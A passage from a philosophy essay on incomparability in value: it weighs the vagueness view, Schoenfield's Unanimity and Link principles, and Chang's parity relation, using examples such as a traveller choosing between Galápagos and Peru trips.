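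Chang also objects that stipulation settles borderline cases but not hard choices. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and no question remains. If we decide to count banking as the better career, the person who has to choose still doesn't know which career to take. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks the gap lies only in our language. A defender of this vagueness view can reply that a new definition of "better" changes the subject, just as a new definition of "bald" doesn't change how much hair the man has. But the defender still has to explain why people care which career is better in a way they rarely care who counts as bald.

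### Definitely better without a better prize

If the vagueness view is right, it may also help with Mira's coin flip over marbles and matchsticks. Every coherent completion ranks the flip above keeping her collection, although she prefers neither prize to the collection. Lederman suggests that betterness might be complete, with gaps only in what is *determinately* better, and that rational preferences might have to follow determinate betterness. The flip could then be determinately better for Mira than keeping her collection, even though neither prize is determinately better than the collection.

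The suggestion doesn't explain why the flip should be determinately better. Lederman's best answer is that determinate betterness might satisfy Independence, continuity and an Archimedean condition, which roughly rules out infinitely large differences in value. If determinate betterness also follows averages when only one item is at stake, and more of both items is always better, then all the functions that represent it rank the flip higher. But many simple and natural models violate the Archimedean condition, and anyone who wants Mira to be free to refuse the flip already rejects Independence.

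X needs less support than the flip, since Dominance and Switch are enough to make X definitely better. But the explanation from determinate betterness requires betterness to be complete, and many philosophers who accept gaps in preference do so because they think there are gaps in value too.

### Filling gaps in the facts about value

Completions can also fill gaps in value itself. Schoenfield assumes that facts about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes and that two outcomes can be on a par. She represents these facts by a set of value functions. One outcome is better than another if every function gives it a higher value, and two are on a par if the functions rank them differently. Since we choose the set to match the facts about outcomes, agreement among the functions supports no new conclusion about them. We can then use the set to compare acts, but this requires a substantive principle.

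According to **Unanimity**, when only value matters, an agent ought to choose one act over another if the first has higher expected value on every combination of an admissible probability function and an admissible value function.

The reference to probability functions covers agents whose opinions are too imprecise for a single probability. With a fair coin, there is only one probability to consider, and X has the higher expected value on every value function, so Unanimity requires the traveller to choose X. To conclude that X is also better, one still has to add that, when only value matters, the act an agent ought to choose is the better one.

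Schoenfield rejects Unanimity because it conflicts with Link, her principle that neither of two acts is required if the agent is certain that neither will bring about more value. For her, expected value matters only as a guide to value. She recognises that her position has a serious drawback. Unanimity holds on every theory in the literature that uses sets of probabilities or values, except the deferentialism that Hare described and then rejected. Deferentialism can permit Y only by giving up coin-flip indifference between food poisoning and at least one of the trips.

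Rabinowicz's analysis suggests a different objection. If the two trips are incommensurable, every value function in the set misdescribes them, whether it ranks the Galápagos higher, ranks Peru higher, or ranks them equally. It isn't clear, then, why the functions' agreement about acts should count for anything. Permissible preferences avoid this problem, because someone can prefer the Galápagos without believing that it is better.

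A defender of Unanimity can answer that only the whole set represents the facts, so no single function has to be accurate. This is how the representation theorems work, but they assume Independence, which implies that X is better than Y without appeal to the functions. If a set of functions fits only the outcomes, we need a separate reason to accept what it implies about acts. Dominance and Switch together provide such a reason for X and Y, though a sound argument for Link would defeat it.

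Schoenfield thinks that her objection also applies if the gaps are vague. In her example, the donor who could give a man a lift by driving east would be certain that neither direction was determinately better. She doubts that it could then be determinately true that the donor ought to go east. Her objection seems weaker here, because on each sharpening, going east does more good for at least one possible location of the charities. So the donor can't be certain that going east won't do more good, and Link, as she states it, does not apply. She would need a version of Link about determinate value, which is much less appealing, because it can be determinate that one of two things is true without being determinate which.

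### Parity as a fourth relation

Most discussions of completions assume that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Chang denies this and treats *parity* as a fourth basic relation, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good". Rabinowicz instead explains parity in terms of permissible preferences.

Chang's argument that such items are comparable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, proceeds by small steps. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is so different that it would be strange to call them equally creative. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart because he is worse. Chang holds that, between such different items,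 a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this to each step back up the line, she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

Elson objects that the argument relies on vagueness. It does resemble the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain's removal seems to turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap. Chang replies that "comparable" can be vague only if at least one of the relations that make items comparable is vague. Defenders of the vagueness view already hold that at least one of these relations is vague, so the reply is unlikely to persuade them.

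If parity exists and the trips are on a par, every complete ordering of them leaves out that fact, because it has to replace parity with one of the other three relations. But parity doesn't determine how X compares with Y. Schoenfield accepts Chang's parity relation and concludes that the traveller may choose Y, while someone who accepts both parity and Switch could conclude that X is better.

Chang's explanation of parity seems to favour the second conclusion. Items are on a par when they differ in kind but belong in the same neighbourhood of value, as two careers or two works of art may. The Galápagos and Peru differ in kind, but Y and Z, considered as prospects before the toss, do not, because they offer the same two trips with the same chances. So no difference in kind prevents Y and Z from being equally good, and if they are, X is better than Y. A critic can answer that the two acts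 differ in kind however the coin lands, but would then have to claim that acts are on a par whenever their outcomes are on a par in every state. Rabinowicz rejects that principle when he accepts Switch.

On this view, agreement among completions can still be evidence of betterness if it doesn't depend on the completions' false comparisons. With a fair coin it doesn't, because the invented difference between the destinations cancels out. With a slightly biased coin, the completions may still agree, but only because they limit how much better one destination can be than the other. A believer in parity denies that there is any such amount, so this agreement is weaker evidence.

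Chang's account of choice suggests another possible role for completions. She thinks that when options are on a par, a person may *commit* to one of them, or to some feature of it, and so create a new reason to choose it. A traveller who commits to seeing wildlife may make the Galápagos trip better for them, and another may do the same for Peru by committing to its ruins. A completion could then describe how the trips would compare after a commitment, and X would be the better act after any commitment that settled the comparison. But Chang also allows people to *drift*, choosing an option for the reasons it already has without committing to it. A traveller who drifts can't appeal to reasons that only a commitment would create, so if X is better for them too, it must be because of the sweetenings and the equal chances.
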